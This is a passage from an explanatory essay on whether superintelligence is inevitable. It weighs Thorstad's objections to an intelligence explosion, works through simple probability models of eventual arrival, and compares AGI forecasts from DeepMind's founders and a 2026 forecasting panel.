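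Bottlenecks can also make progress slower than the table shows. If each doubling needs a new generation of chips that takes two years to design and manufacture, ten doublings take at least 20 years, however productive the researchers are. Evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is mixed, so nobody knows which row is closest to reality. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

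Thorstad also argues that even rapid growth in computing power produces only slow growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements.

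How serious this is depends on the scale. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to outscore them by about 10 to 1. With a lead of 800 rating points, the ratio is 100 to 1. Each equal gain in rating therefore multiplies a program's advantage, and a program can become unbeatable by people even if its rating rises at a constant rate. Thorstad is right that talk of intelligence growing a thousandfold means little without a unit of measurement, but the same problem affects his claim that it grows slowly.

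His objections are strong against an explosion within months but weaker against the second inference, which doesn't require progress to accelerate. Even in the third row of the table, where every doubling takes longer than the last, a thousandfold gain takes 50 years. The process could stop if further gains came to cost more than anyone would pay.

### When is something only a matter of time?

An event is only a matter of time if its chance of happening approaches 100% as the years pass. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody builds a superintelligence, if nobody has done so already. The chance that it exists after t years is

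1 − 0.95^t

which is 64% after 20 years, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. But this assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. If it starts at 5% and halves every year, because ideas run out or investors lose interest, the total never reaches even 10%.

A permanent halt would have a similar effect. If the yearly chance of success stays at 5% and there is a 1% chance each year that governments stop the work for good, superintelligence arrives first in about five out of six cases. AI Impacts calls incentives a relatively uncertain step in its argument, since legal or social penalties could outweigh the profits. Useful technologies sometimes disappear for commercial reasons too. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

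The second inference therefore fails as stated. Parity on every task would make it very hard to argue that brains have something machines can't replicate, and it would make superintelligence considerably more likely. But it would guarantee superintelligence only if further gains were possible in most domains, they stayed affordable, and people kept paying for them, and none of these conditions follows from parity. The first is likely on present evidence, at least where the best possible performance is far above human level. The other two depend partly on political and business decisions that nobody has made yet.

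Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people differ by decades. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In November, according to Digg, another co-founder, Shane Legg, gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" will arrive before 2028.

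*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from an outside panel. The panel forecast when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events. Both medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they don't show whether the panel thinks it will.

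Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A system could have every human ability at an ordinary level and still perform worse than the best tenth of lawyers or architects, and the panel's milestone requires success in every such occupation. Hassabis and Legg also know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but their company benefits when people expect rapid progress.

The panel answered in April and May, when every leading model still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 and most of the year's mathematical discoveries hadn't happened. Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI. On 1 September, Fortnow and Gasarch agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem "for a while". A week later, OpenAI announced that it had solved one. In January, Gasarch had expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well fast programs can approximate the best answer,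 to take another 10 to 20 years, but AI proved it within months. Gasarch has also been too optimistic. In 2006, he predicted that somebody would prove the conjecture by 2011.

All of these surprises came in mathematics and computer games, where feedback is quick. They are a good reason to expect earlier dates for similar work, but a weaker one for occupations where it takes years to learn whether a decision was right. The panel's milestone includes those occupations, so 2050 may be much too late for most professional work but still reasonable for the last few occupations.
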